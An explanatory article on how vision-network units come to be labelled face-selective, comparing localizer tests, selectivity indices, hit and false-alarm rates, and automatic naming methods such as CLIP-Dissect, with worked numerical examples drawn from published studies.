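# Why face-selective units in vision models respond to animals, athletes and clothing, and how to check what such units detect

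## What it means to call a unit face-selective

A face-selective unit is a component of an artificial neural network for vision that responds more strongly to pictures of faces than to the other pictures in a test. The term comes from neuroscience, where it describes regions such as the fusiform face area, a patch of human visual cortex that responds more to faces than to other objects. Researchers who compare networks with brains have borrowed the term and the test. The label describes a result on one set of images and doesn't explain why the unit responded as it did. Some face-selective units also respond strongly to dogs, ball players or clothing.

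In an invented example, a researcher shows a network 40 pictures from each of five categories. One unit's average response is 6.0 to faces, 4.0 to bodies, 2.5 to objects, 2.0 to scenes and 1.0 to words. Faces have the highest average, so the unit passes the test for face selectivity. The researcher then runs 50,000 ordinary photographs through the same network. The unit responds most strongly to a spaniel (11), followed by a baseball pitcher (10.5) and a football shirt on a hanger (10). Its strongest response to a portrait is only 9. Both results are correct, because the test had no category for dogs, athletes or shirts and so could not show how the unit responds to them.

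*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that shows a network's internal activity live as someone moves in front of a webcam. The network was a near copy of AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier, trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 categories. Filter 151 in the fifth layer responded to faces even when their size, pose or lighting changed. The nine training images that activated it most strongly all showed human faces, so anyone who had seen only those images would reasonably have called it a human-face detector. But it also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions, so Yosinski and colleagues described it as a detector of different types of faces.

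### Units, responses and filters

A vision network turns an image into successive layers of numbers, and the last layer gives a score for each possible category. A unit is one of the numbers in the earlier layers. Its response, or activation, is the value that number takes for a given image.

In a convolutional network, these numbers come from filters, which are small grids of weights. At each place in the image, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights, adds up the products, and replaces any negative sum with zero. Suppose a filter has two weights of +1 above two weights of −1. Over a patch with brightness 9 and 8 in the top row and 2 and 1 in the bottom row, the sum is 17 − 3 = 14. Over an evenly lit patch, it is 0. Over the first patch turned upside down, it is −14, which becomes 0. This filter therefore responds where a bright area lies above a dark one. Training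 sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network's final scores fit the labels of the training images.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*), and the network applies each one at every fourth pixel. Filters in later layers do the same sum on the output of the layer below, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that filters in a similar network responded to corners and edges in the second layer, textures and text in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards and dogs in the fifth.

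A filter is applied at many positions, so it produces a grid of values. In AlexNet's fifth layer, each of the 256 filters produces a 13 by 13 grid. Some researchers take the highest value in the grid as the response of the whole filter, which gives 256 units. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* instead treats every position in every grid as a separate unit, because positions that share a filter still seem to differ in selectivity. This gives 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units in the same layer. A percentage of face-selective units therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of unit the researchers counted.

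### How a unit gets the label

Many labels come from a localizer, a standard set of pictures in a few categories that brain researchers use to find face-selective cortex. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, followed a typical procedure. They used 40 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes and words, plus 40 scrambled scenes and 40 scrambled words to control for simple features such as edges and texture. They recorded every unit's response to all 240 pictures and counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five categories, in five separate tests (p < 0.05). In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a more recent ImageNet classifier, 2.20% of the units passed. In the CLIP version of ResNet-50, which was trained on pairs of pictures and text, 3.78% passed, although in many layers the CLIP units preferred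 their category less strongly.

Studies use quite different criteria for calling a unit face-selective. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used 288 pictures in most categories and required a unit to respond more strongly to faces in every comparison, at about p = 7 × 10⁻¹². Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, first required only a stronger response to faces than to objects and scenes, at p < 0.001, and then checked the resulting group of units on two further sets of pictures. About 3.6% of units were face-selective in the final layer of their eight networks, which were trained on ImageNet without labels.

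The other common way to label a unit is by its top-activating images. A researcher runs a large collection of images through the network and looks at the few that produce the unit's highest responses. Yosinski and colleagues looked at nine. Gale and colleagues examined a procedure that used the top 60 and called a unit a "lamp detector" if more than three quarters of those images showed lamps. *Feature Visualization* describes a variant that generates an image instead. The researcher starts from random noise, changes it step by step to raise the unit's response, and then looks at the result.

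These methods can lead to different names for the same unit. The localizer averages a unit's weak and strong responses, but only over a handful of categories. The top nine images can come from any category in the collection, but they leave out how the unit responds to the thousands of images ranked below them. Gale and colleagues compared several measures on AlexNet and found that even the most selective units missed many members of their supposed category or responded to many images outside it, and often did both.

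### Early reports of single face units

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos and looked for a unit whose response distinguished faces from other things. Their test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were photographs of faces and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that sorted the images best. The best unit sorted 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 simple linear filters and 64.8% for always answering "no face".

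That was a striking result for a network trained without labels, and Le and colleagues supported it with the 48 test images that excited the unit most and a synthesised ideal image, all of which showed faces. But at 81.7% accuracy, the unit still misclassified nearly 6,800 of the 37,000 test images, and the top 48 are only a little over one in a thousand of the set. The accuracy is probably slightly inflated too, because Le and colleagues used the same images to choose the unit and to score it. A control experiment gives better evidence that faces mattered. When they used a face detector to remove training images with faces and trained the network again, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the level of a simple filter. That is still above 64.8%, so something other than experience with faces also helps to separate the test images with faces from those without, unless the face detector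 missed many faces.

None of ImageNet's labelled categories is "face". In *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks* (2018), Malakhova tested whether a network trained on ImageNet would still have face filters, using VGG-16, a deeper classifier than AlexNet. Malakhova collected 300 pictures from the web in four categories: faces, dogs, cars, and objects in which people see a face (face pareidolia). For every filter, Malakhova took the highest value in its map for each picture and calculated what share of the filter's total response came from each category. Some filters preferred faces, but more preferred dogs, as Malakhova had expected from ImageNet's mix of categories, which includes many dog breeds.

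The ranking is more useful than the individual figures, because the paper plots proportions without giving counts and uses a cut-off share of 0.01. Taken literally, that is very low, since a filter with no preference among four equally large categories would give each a share of 0.25. The cut-off also doesn't require a category's share to be the largest, so the same filter can count for both dogs and faces. The study therefore cannot show how many of the "face" filters would have been better described as dog filters that respond to people.

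### Four explanations of a strong response to something else

There are four possible explanations for the responses to the spaniel, the pitcher and the shirt, and they have different consequences for the label "face-selective".

The simplest explanation for a face-selective unit's response to a picture from a non-face category is that the picture contains a face. A photograph of a baseball pitcher, for example, usually contains an incidental face, meaning one that the category label doesn't mention. A researcher who sorts pictures by category will count that photograph as a non-face. Yosinski and colleagues pointed out that many ImageNet images contain faces, although ImageNet has no face class. Le and colleagues drew their "no face" pictures at random from ImageNet, so some of their unit's apparent errors may have been correct responses to faces. If this explanation holds, the unit is face-selective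 and the researcher sorted the pictures wrongly. Covering the pitcher's face should then remove most of the response.

A unit that responds to two dark eyes above a dark nose on a rounded head will respond to both spaniels and people. In *Brain-Aligned Category-Selective Features from Contrastive Learning*, Janini and Cichy (2025) found that the face-selective units of one network, taken together, responded more strongly to animal faces than to objects. They also responded more strongly to objects that look like faces than to other objects, and to curved things than to angular ones, but no more strongly to cartoon faces than to objects. The features these units detect can therefore be more general than a face in one respect and narrower in another. Whether "face-selective" is the wrong name depends on what counts as a face. Yosinski and colleagues counted the lion's face as one, but in a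 test that counts only human faces, the same response would be a false alarm.

A unit may also respond to something that merely accompanies faces. Growing an image from noise, as *Feature Visualization* does, can reveal this because the image may show the accompanying feature without the face. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), a blog post on the last convolutional layer of the network VGG-S, shows units that seem to detect collars and people's shoulders. In the image grown for the collar unit, the collar is recognisable but the face above it is only a flesh-coloured blob. Portraits would presumably excite this unit because people in them tend to wear collars. A unit can also respond to the background. Zeiler and Fergus describe a filter whose nine top pictures seemed to have little in common until they traced the response back to the pixels and found that it came from the grass behind the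 objects. The face label is wrong for a unit that responds only to what accompanies faces. Its preference for faces is real on the test images, but it is spurious selectivity, which comes from a confound, a property that varies together with the category under test. The collar unit should still respond to the shirt on its hanger, but not to a face cropped at the chin.

Finally, the unit may have no single preference. Dipani and Ratan Murty stress that the usual definition covers both a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to nearly everything but slightly more to faces. The invented unit is closer to the second kind, since its response to bodies is two thirds of its response to faces. A unit can also respond strongly to two or more unrelated things. The top nine images for filter number 2 in the fifth layer of Yosinski and colleagues' network all showed dog faces, but the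 filter also responded to the flowers on a blanket. Because a unit like this doesn't detect one thing, covering the face in one picture or removing the collar in another will not settle what it detects.

Several of these explanations can be true of one unit. The shirt on the hanger has no face, so an incidental face cannot explain the response to it, though one may well explain the response to the pitcher. A unit that detects collars but also responds weakly to eyes would pass some checks for a genuine face unit and fail others.

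### A wrong label and wrong evidence

Spurious selectivity means that a researcher has misnamed a unit. It is easy to confuse with a better-known fault in the network itself, where a classifier relies on a spurious cue, such as using the meadow to recognise a cow.

The filter that responds most strongly to a picture can respond to one part of it while the network's answer depends on another. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of several objects. For each position of the square, they recorded the total response of the filter that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture, and the probability the network gave to the correct category. That filter responded to the faces, but the probability of the correct category dropped when the square covered the dog. The network had many other filters to use in classifying the picture. Zeiler and Fergus chose this single picture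 as an illustration, so it shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often.

A wrong label and poor evidence are separate problems, and either can occur alone. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that a network without a face category learns about faces because they are useful partial information for its other decisions. Suppose a unit detects faces, and the network uses it to raise the score for "volleyball" because photographs of volleyballs tend to include players. The unit's label is right, but a face is poor evidence of a volleyball, which could also be photographed alone on a beach. Alternatively, a researcher might label a unit "face-selective" when it detects collars, and the network might use that unit to recognise suits. Collars are good evidence of suits, so only the label needs correcting.

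## Choosing a selectivity measure and a comparison

The unit in the opening example passed the test because faces had the highest of five average responses. Some of the stricter criteria also compare averages, some take into account how much the responses vary as well, and others count the images that produce a response above a threshold. With any measure, the result also depends on which non-face images researchers use.

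### Ratios of average responses

The face selectivity index compares two averages. If F is a unit's average response to faces and N its average response to non-faces, then:

face selectivity index = (F − N) / (F + N)

The index is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when the unit doesn't respond to non-faces at all. A unit that responds twice as strongly to faces as to non-faces has F = 2N, so its index is N / 3N = 1/3, which is the usual cut-off. An index of c corresponds to a ratio F / N of (1 + c) / (1 − c), so a cut-off of 0.3 lets in units that respond as little as 1.86 times as strongly to faces.

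Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, used the index to find face-selective units in networks that they were comparing with the face areas of macaque monkeys. They showed each network 50 frontal faces and 50 objects, and subtracted each unit's response to a blank image before calculating the index. The subtraction can change whether a unit passes. Without it, a unit that averages 3.0 for faces and 2.0 for objects has an index of 0.20 and fails. If the unit's response to a blank image is 1.2, subtraction lowers the averages to 1.8 and 0.8, the index rises to 0.38, and the unit passes. Subtraction can also make an average negative, which can push the index outside its usual range of −1 to 1. For example, averages of 0.5 for faces and −0.1 for objects would give an index of 1.5. Raman and Hosoya set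 the index to 1 when only the object average was negative, and to −1 when only the face average was negative.

Raman and Hosoya found that some units in the lowest layers, which detect simple local patterns, also passed their cut-off. They suggest that these units may not deserve to be called face-selective, and may have passed because of the statistics of face pictures, such as the emphasis on the eyes.

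Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) has the same formula as the index, but N is the average over every image outside the class in a large labelled collection. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a few other classes that excite the unit hardly affect that average. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to every image in ten classes and with 0 to everything else. If the classes are equally large, N for any one of the ten is 90 / 999 ≈ 0.09, so the unit gets a nearly perfect CCMAS of 0.98 for each of them.

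A preference can also become stronger while the number of units that have it falls. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* compared untrained networks with networks trained on ImageNet and added face pictures. After training, the face-selective units had a higher index, but their number fell from 4,267 to 3,585. Anyone who reported only the count would conclude that training had weakened face selectivity.

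### Allowing for the spread of responses

The index takes no account of how much a unit's response varies from one picture to the next. The measure d-prime (d′) does, because it divides the difference between the averages by the typical standard deviation within the two groups:

d′ = (F − N) / √((s_F² + s_N²) / 2)

Here s_F and s_N are the standard deviations for faces and non-faces. Two units that both average 1.0 for faces and 0.5 for non-faces have the same index, 1/3. If one has a standard deviation of 0.1 for both categories, its d′ is 5 and its responses to faces and non-faces hardly overlap. If the other has a standard deviation of 1.0 for both, its d′ is only 0.5, and many non-faces produce a higher response than many faces. Conversely, a unit that averages 10 for faces and 9 for non-faces, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, has a fairly high d′ of 2 but an index of only 0.05.

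A two-sample t-test uses the same difference but also takes the number of pictures into account:

t = (F − N) / √(s_F² / n_F + s_N² / n_N)

With n pictures in each group, t = d′ × √(n / 2), so more pictures give the same unit a higher t and a smaller p-value. The very low p-value that Dipani and Ratan Murty required corresponds to t > 7, but with 288 pictures per category, √(n / 2) is 12, so a d′ of 0.58 was enough. If the responses follow a normal distribution, a d′ of 0.58 means that a randomly chosen face produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen picture from the other category about 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 40 pictures per category, the same unit would reach a t of only 2.6. A p-value shows how confident a researcher can be that there is some difference, but it is a poor guide to the size of that difference.

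Localizer studies usually run the t-test pairwise, once for each non-face category. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) does this with a threshold based on the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. A layer can have tens of thousands of units, so without such a correction many would pass a single comparison at p < 0.05 by chance.

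The rank-sum test uses only the order of the responses. The researcher ranks the pictures from both groups together, from weakest response to strongest, and adds up the ranks of the faces. If three faces produce responses of 9, 4 and 3, and three objects produce 5, 2 and 1, the faces have ranks 6, 4 and 3, which add up to 13 out of a possible 15. Raising the 9 to 900 would greatly increase the average response to faces but leave the rank sum at 13. A few extreme responses therefore can't dominate the result, although the p-value still depends on the number of pictures.

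### The choice of non-faces

Suppose a unit's average response is 1.0 to faces, 0.3 to objects, 0.8 to animals, 0.7 to athletes and 0.6 to shirts. The standard deviation is 0.3 in every category, and the researcher has 288 pictures of each.

| Comparison for faces | Average response to the comparison | Face selectivity index | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3 | 0.54 | 28 |
| Shirts | 0.6 | 0.25 | 16 |
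| Athletes | 0.7 | 0.18 | 12 |
| Animals | 0.8 | 0.11 | 8 |
| All four, weighted equally | 0.6 | 0.25 | – |

The unit passes as face-selective when faces are compared with objects, because the index is far above 1/3, but it fails when they are compared with animals, where the index is 0.11. It also fails against all four groups together, but only because the groups are weighted equally. If 70% of the non-face images are objects and 10% come from each of the other groups, the average response to non-faces falls to 0.42 and the index rises to 0.41. A researcher can therefore make the unit pass by adding more images of objects.

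The pairwise t-test doesn't solve this problem, even though the unit has to pass against each category separately. This unit passes at t > 7, even against animals, although its response to animals is four fifths of its response to faces. Passing guarantees only that none of the included categories has a higher average response than faces, and the localizer that Dipani and Ratan Murty used had no separate category for animals, athletes or shirts.

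Leaving a category out of the test can change how a unit is labelled. Dyck (2025) used a localizer on networks trained to recognise objects and found face-selective units, body-selective units and mixed units that responded to both. Many of the mixed units would presumably count as face-selective in a test with only faces, objects and scenes.

### Hits, false alarms and the share of faces

Averages don't show how reliably a unit responds to individual images. To measure this, a researcher can set a response threshold and calculate the share of face images that exceed it (the hit rate) and the share of non-face images that do (the false-alarm rate). The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is called informedness. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that exceeds the threshold equally often for both kinds of image.

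Precision is the share of the images above the threshold that contain a face. When a researcher looks at a unit's top 60 images and finds 50 faces, the precision is 50 / 60 = 83%. Unlike the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, precision depends on how common faces are in the collection. If faces make up a share b of the images, H is the hit rate and A the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)A)

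A unit's precision, the share of images above its threshold that contain a face, depends on how common faces are in the collection, even if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Suppose a unit has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 170 of 1,000 images contain a face, the unit responds above threshold to 102 of them and to 83 of the other 830, so its precision is 102 out of 185, or 55%. If 500 of the images contain a face, the numbers become 300 and 50, and precision rises to 86%. If only 10 do, it drops to 6%.

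The false-alarm rate also has a weakness, because it depends on which non-faces the collection contains. A rate of 10% could mean 10% of every category, or 50% of the animals and almost none of the furniture. A researcher has to calculate the rate for each category to tell these cases apart.

### Misleadingly high scores in older networks

In 2020, Gale and colleagues applied many of these measures to 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet. They tested the units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. They used ImageNet's classes as categories, so their main example is a butterfly rather than a face, but the same problems apply to any category.

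CCMAS was the most generous measure. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units scored above 0.9 for some class, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 in their top 60 images. High CCMAS scores were also a poor basis for naming a unit. One unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most frequent class among its top images was "orangutan", at 14%. Another unit scored 0.93 for a class that made up only 1% of its top 100 images. Volunteers agreed that images generated to excite one filter in the last convolutional layer showed dogs. The photograph that excited this filter most was of a flat-coated retriever, but its highest CCMAS was for "monitor".

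Gale and colleagues trace part of the problem to the many images that produce no response. In data they made up to illustrate this, a unit that responds to only one image has a CCMAS of 1, the same as a unit that responds strongly to every image of a class. The measure can also be far too low. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to one class, scores only 0.06 even though all its top images come from that class.

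Precision was misleading because it described so few images. Monarch butterflies made up 59 of the top 60 images for one unit, which meets the three-quarters rule for an "object detector". But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images has a hit rate of about 5%, and 72 of the monarchs produced no response. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class produced a higher response than every image outside it. The highest share for any unit in the network was 8%.

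They then found the threshold that gave each unit its highest informedness. The best score was 0.91, for another unit that preferred monarchs. The paper reports a false-alarm rate above 99% for this unit, but that figure is the share of images above the threshold that were not monarchs. The false-alarm rate as defined above can be at most 9%, because informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the hit rate cannot exceed 100%.

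The very high figure comes mainly from the rarity of monarchs, which were 0.17% of the collection. A false-alarm rate of 9% on the other 720,295 images would produce about 65,000 false alarms, against at most 1,241 hits, so about 98% of the images above the threshold would not be monarchs. If 17% of the collection were monarchs, the same rates would lower that share to about 30%. The unit is a bad butterfly detector for this collection, but it separates monarchs from most other photographs. The 5% hit rate among the top images is better evidence against the name "monarch detector" than the 99% figure.

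Gale and colleagues found a similar conflict between measures in VGG-16 and in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses, to test units that an automatic labelling method had identified as bus detectors. One of the two highest-rated units in a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes had an average response of 157.6 to buses and 15.2 to other images, for a CCMAS of 0.82. It gave some response to 99% of the buses, but also to 49% of the other images. These are its hit rate and false-alarm rate with a threshold just above zero. The highest-rated unit in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had a CCMAS of 0.52, yet none of its top 100 images showed a bus. It responded to 99% of the buses and 82% of the other images.

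Gale and colleagues conclude from these results that the hidden layers of such networks contain no object detectors. Whether that is right depends on how strictly "detector" is defined, and they accept that this is partly a question of terminology. Buses make up 0.3% of the collection but appeared in 53 of the VGG-16 unit's top 100 images, nearly 180 times the rate expected by chance. The unit clearly responds to something associated with buses. Gale and colleagues think the butterfly unit similarly responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. In a face-selective unit, this kind of response would be spurious selectivity.

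### Four measures on one network

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared measures of face selectivity. They showed the pictures from a standard localizer to a VGG-16 trained to recognise both individual faces and objects. They then applied four criteria to the same units: a selectivity index above 0.3, a d′ above 0.65, a rank-sum test at p < 0.001, and pairwise t-tests at p < 0.05, corrected for the number of tests.

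The index classified up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, while none of the other criteria classified more than 3%. The difference probably comes partly from what faces are compared with. As described, the index compares faces with all non-faces together, while the rank-sum test and t-tests require a unit to prefer faces to each of the other categories. The index also ignores the spread of responses, so it can include a unit whose high average comes from strong responses to only a few faces.

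The order of the measures changed when Lado and Dobs combined all the positions of a filter into one value. They then found the most face-selective filters with d′, up to 35% of the total. Combining positions probably evens out some of the variation between pictures, which would raise d′ without any change in the filter's weights. Taking the mean across positions gave fewer face-selective filters than taking the maximum.

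Lado and Dobs also ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by the effect of a lesion, which means setting a filter's output to zero and measuring what the network then does worse. Of the four measures, the index came closest to this ranking, with a correlation of r = −0.29. The minus sign probably comes from the calculation, because they correlated the ranks from one measure with the raw values from the other. If rank 1 goes to the top filter, perfect agreement gives −1. They don't state the direction of the ranking, but their description of the index as the closest match fits this reading. The agreement is weak either way, since one ordering accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other (0.29² ≈ 0.08).

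Lado and Dobs also chose 96 filters with each measure and trained a simple classifier on their responses to tell 100 people apart. The accuracy was very similar for all four measures, which they take as a sign that each measure finds filters with comparable information about faces. Without the same test on 96 randomly chosen filters, it is hard to know whether selecting filters with these measures improved the accuracy. The study is a short conference paper about one kind of network, but it does show that the percentage of units counted as face-selective can change severalfold when only the measure changes.

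### What to report

A category contrast reduces a unit's behaviour to a few averages, and units that behave very differently can have the same averages. The unit in the table has an index of 0.54 against objects, and so does a unit that averages 1.0 for faces and 0.3 for objects but doesn't respond to animals, athletes or shirts. A researcher who shows only faces and objects cannot tell the two units apart.

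Network units and brain regions can pass the same kind of selectivity test and still respond differently to other pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, used a standard localizer to find category-selective units in 35 networks, then compared them with nine category-selective brain regions on 515 other pictures. The median correlation of average responses was 0.71 between the same region in different people and 0.56 between the networks and the brain. For the detailed pattern of responses within a region, the figures were 0.47 and 0.21. The differences between the networks and the brain included their responses to animal faces and clothing.

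A researcher who wants to justify a label also needs a measure that gives a lower score when the label is wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for this property. They took a label that fitted a unit and made it too narrow, by randomly removing half of the images it covered, or too broad, by adding random images until it covered twice as many. A good measure should score both altered labels lower than the original.

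The plain difference between averages often failed when the label was too narrow. Suppose a unit's response is 1 for 100 of 10,000 images and 0 for the rest. With the correct label, the difference is 1. If the label covers only half of those 100, the other 50 join the 9,900 images that produce no response, and the difference is still 0.995. Similarly, a unit that responds equally to human faces and dogs could get an almost perfect score for "human faces" if dogs were rare among the non-faces. Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test the face selectivity index, but it uses the same two averages and would hardly change in the first example either.

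The share of top images that fit the label failed in the opposite case, when the label was too broad. If all of a unit's top images show human faces, they also all show people, so the label "person" gets the same perfect score as "human face". Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure recall, but Gale and colleagues call it precision.

Five measures passed both checks. One is the correlation between the unit's response and the presence of the labelled thing, coded as 1 or 0 for each image. Another is the F1 score, which combines precision and the hit rate:

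F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

In the example with 10,000 images, F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 when the label covers half of the right images. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose function was already known, such as those that give a network's final scores. They scored each measure from 0 to 1 by how well it ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, and the difference between averages scored 0.70. But a measure that passes these checks can still depend on the mix of images in the collection. For the unit with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, F1 is 0.57 when 17% of the images contain a face and 0.71 when half of them do.

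No single number is enough, so a report of a face-selective unit should give its average response and standard deviation for every category, along with the number of pictures in each. Readers can then calculate the index, d′ or t. If there is room for only one index, the most informative compares faces with the non-face category that has the highest average, because the unit's average preference for faces is smallest there. For the unit in the table, this index is 0.11, against animals. An index against all non-faces pooled should come with the share of pictures from each category.

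The report should also give the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at a stated threshold, with a separate false-alarm rate for each non-face category. The researcher should choose the threshold on one set of images and measure the rates on another, because a threshold will look slightly too good on the set it was chosen to fit. Any figure for precision or F1 should come with the share of images that contain a face, which someone has to work out by checking the images themselves for incidental faces.

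## Names taken from top images and from automatic labelling

A selectivity measure can test only categories that a researcher has already chosen. A unit's top-activating images, or an image synthesised to excite it (neuroscientists also use this method on monkey neurons), can reveal a preference for dogs or shirts that a localizer would miss. A person or a program can then name the unit based on these images.

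Top images usually share several things, so they can fit more than one name. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) had a language model describe units in the last layer of a ResNet-50 from their top images alone. Each of these units gives the score for one ImageNet class. The model described the unit for "tench", a freshwater fish, as "people holding fish", presumably because anglers like to pose with their catch. The description may be accurate, since the network could well use the angler to recognise the fish. But if every top image shows a person and a fish, the images fit "tench" and "people holding fish" equally well. Testing which name is right requires images of a fish without an angler or an angler without a fish.

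### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the person who looks at the images with CLIP. CLIP turns any picture or piece of text into a list of numbers, and its training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the picture. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products therefore gives a score for how well a word fits an image. The program needs a collection of probe images, which can be unlabelled, and a list of possible names, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It works in three steps:

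1. CLIP scores every probe image against every word. For 50,000 images and 20,000 words, this gives a table of a billion scores.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records each unit's response, averaged over all positions in the image.
3. For each unit, the program compares the scores with the responses and picks the word that matches best.

Oikarinen and Weng tried several ways of matching. In the one that worked best, the program converts CLIP's scores for an image into probabilities, one for each word. It multiplies a word's probabilities across the unit's top images to measure how well the word fits them all. It then corrects for words that fit the top images of many units:

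score = log(fit to this unit's top images) − log(average fit across the units in the layer)

Suppose a unit has three top images. CLIP gives "face" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.10, and gives "jersey" 0.4 each time, which multiplies to 0.064, so "face" fits better. But if the average fit across the layer is 0.02 for "face" and 0.004 for "jersey", then "face" is only 5 times above its average while "jersey" is 16 times above, and the unit is named "jersey". In a layer where many units respond to people, a unit is named "face" only if "face" fits it unusually well.

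The actual program bases the name on only the top 100 images, and gives slightly less weight to the lower-ranked ones among them.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the program on the last layer of a ResNet-50, where the right name for each unit is its class. With ImageNet photographs as probe images and the 1,000 class names as the word list, 95% of the names were correct. With probe images from CIFAR-100, which are tiny pictures in 100 other categories, only 46% were correct. The word list also affected how close the chosen word was in meaning to the class name. The average similarity, where 1 means the same meaning, was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 with the class names. Hidden units have no official right name, so Oikarinen and Weng rated the names of 500 randomly chosen units themselves and judged about 65% of them a good match.

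If the list lacks the right term, the program returns another word from it. With ImageNet's class names, which don't include "face", even a perfect face unit would get another name, perhaps "wig" or "sunglasses". A list of common words contains "face" and "collar" but no phrase such as "collar below a chin". *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to four vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The names CLIP-Dissect returned included "aaa", "slashdot" and "firefox".

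A cut-off can remove the poorest matches. Dorszewski and colleagues kept a name only if its score was above the average for its layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer. A cut-off at the average will remove about half the names in most layers, however good they are, so these counts don't estimate how many units have a clear meaning.

CLIP-Dissect can also name a unit after something that is absent from the probe images. When the probe images came from CIFAR-100, which has no bird pictures, it still found the correct species for 22 of the 59 bird units in the last layer. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A unit can therefore get the name "face" from images that contain no faces, so anyone who uses the name should look at the images that produced it.

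### A language model proposes a name and tests it

Hoang and colleagues used GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to name 512 units near the end of CLIP's ResNet-50 without a word list. For each unit, they took the top 100 images from a million web pictures and kept the 36 that were most alike according to CLIP. They arranged these in a grid and asked GPT-4V what the pictures had in common.

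The names were more specific than those from an older program, MILAN, which labelled 168 of the 512 units "text". But keeping only similar images can hide a unit's second preference. If 60 of the top 100 images show faces and 40 show flowers, the 36 images kept could all show faces, and GPT-4V would receive no images of flowers.

Hoang and colleagues then tested each name on new pictures. A second language model named a broader category for the proposed concept and five other members of that category. It wrote captions that mentioned either the concept or one of the other members, and an image generator turned the captions into 50 pictures of the concept and 50 of the other members. Pairing each picture of the concept with each of the others gives 2,500 pairs. The score is the share of pairs in which the picture of the concept produces the stronger response, so a score of 0.5 is no better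 than chance.

The test used pictures from related categories because random pictures would make it too easy. A unit that detects golden retrievers probably responds more to corgis than to chairs, so the wrong name "corgi" would get a high score if pictures of corgis were compared with pictures of furniture. It would fail if they were compared with pictures of golden retrievers.

GPT-4V named neuron 11 "nfl team merchandise", after the American football league. The pictures of this concept included a football helmet and a fan's jersey, hat and scarf. One related concept was tennis team merchandise, which the generator depicted as a player in an outfit with a team logo. The score was 0.984, so the NFL picture produced the stronger response in about 2,460 of the 2,500 pairs. A unit that detected sportswear or team logos in general should have responded to the tennis outfit too, so "sportswear"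 and "team logos" are unlikely to be the right names.

The name "American football" would probably have scored just as well. To decide between the two names, a researcher could show the unit an image of an NFL logo on a coffee mug and an image of a football game without any merchandise.

The choice of relatives is a more serious problem for face-selective units. The relatives of "human face" might be dog faces and cat faces, or hands and feet. A collar isn't a kind of face or a body part, so it wouldn't be one of them. But a generated picture of a human face often includes a collar, while a picture of a dog's face usually doesn't. A unit that detects collars could therefore get a high score for "human face".

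### The range below the top images

Both programs use at most the top 100 images. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) examined lower-ranked images in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They trained a small network to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could identify those shapes by position alone.

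O'Mahony and colleagues then ranked the images by the response of the output unit for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no sign that being on the left mattered. They also drew six images at random from around the point where the response changes from positive to negative. Three of these showed other shapes on the left, and most of the squares were not on the left. The network had evidently learned to use position as well as shape, which the top images did not show.

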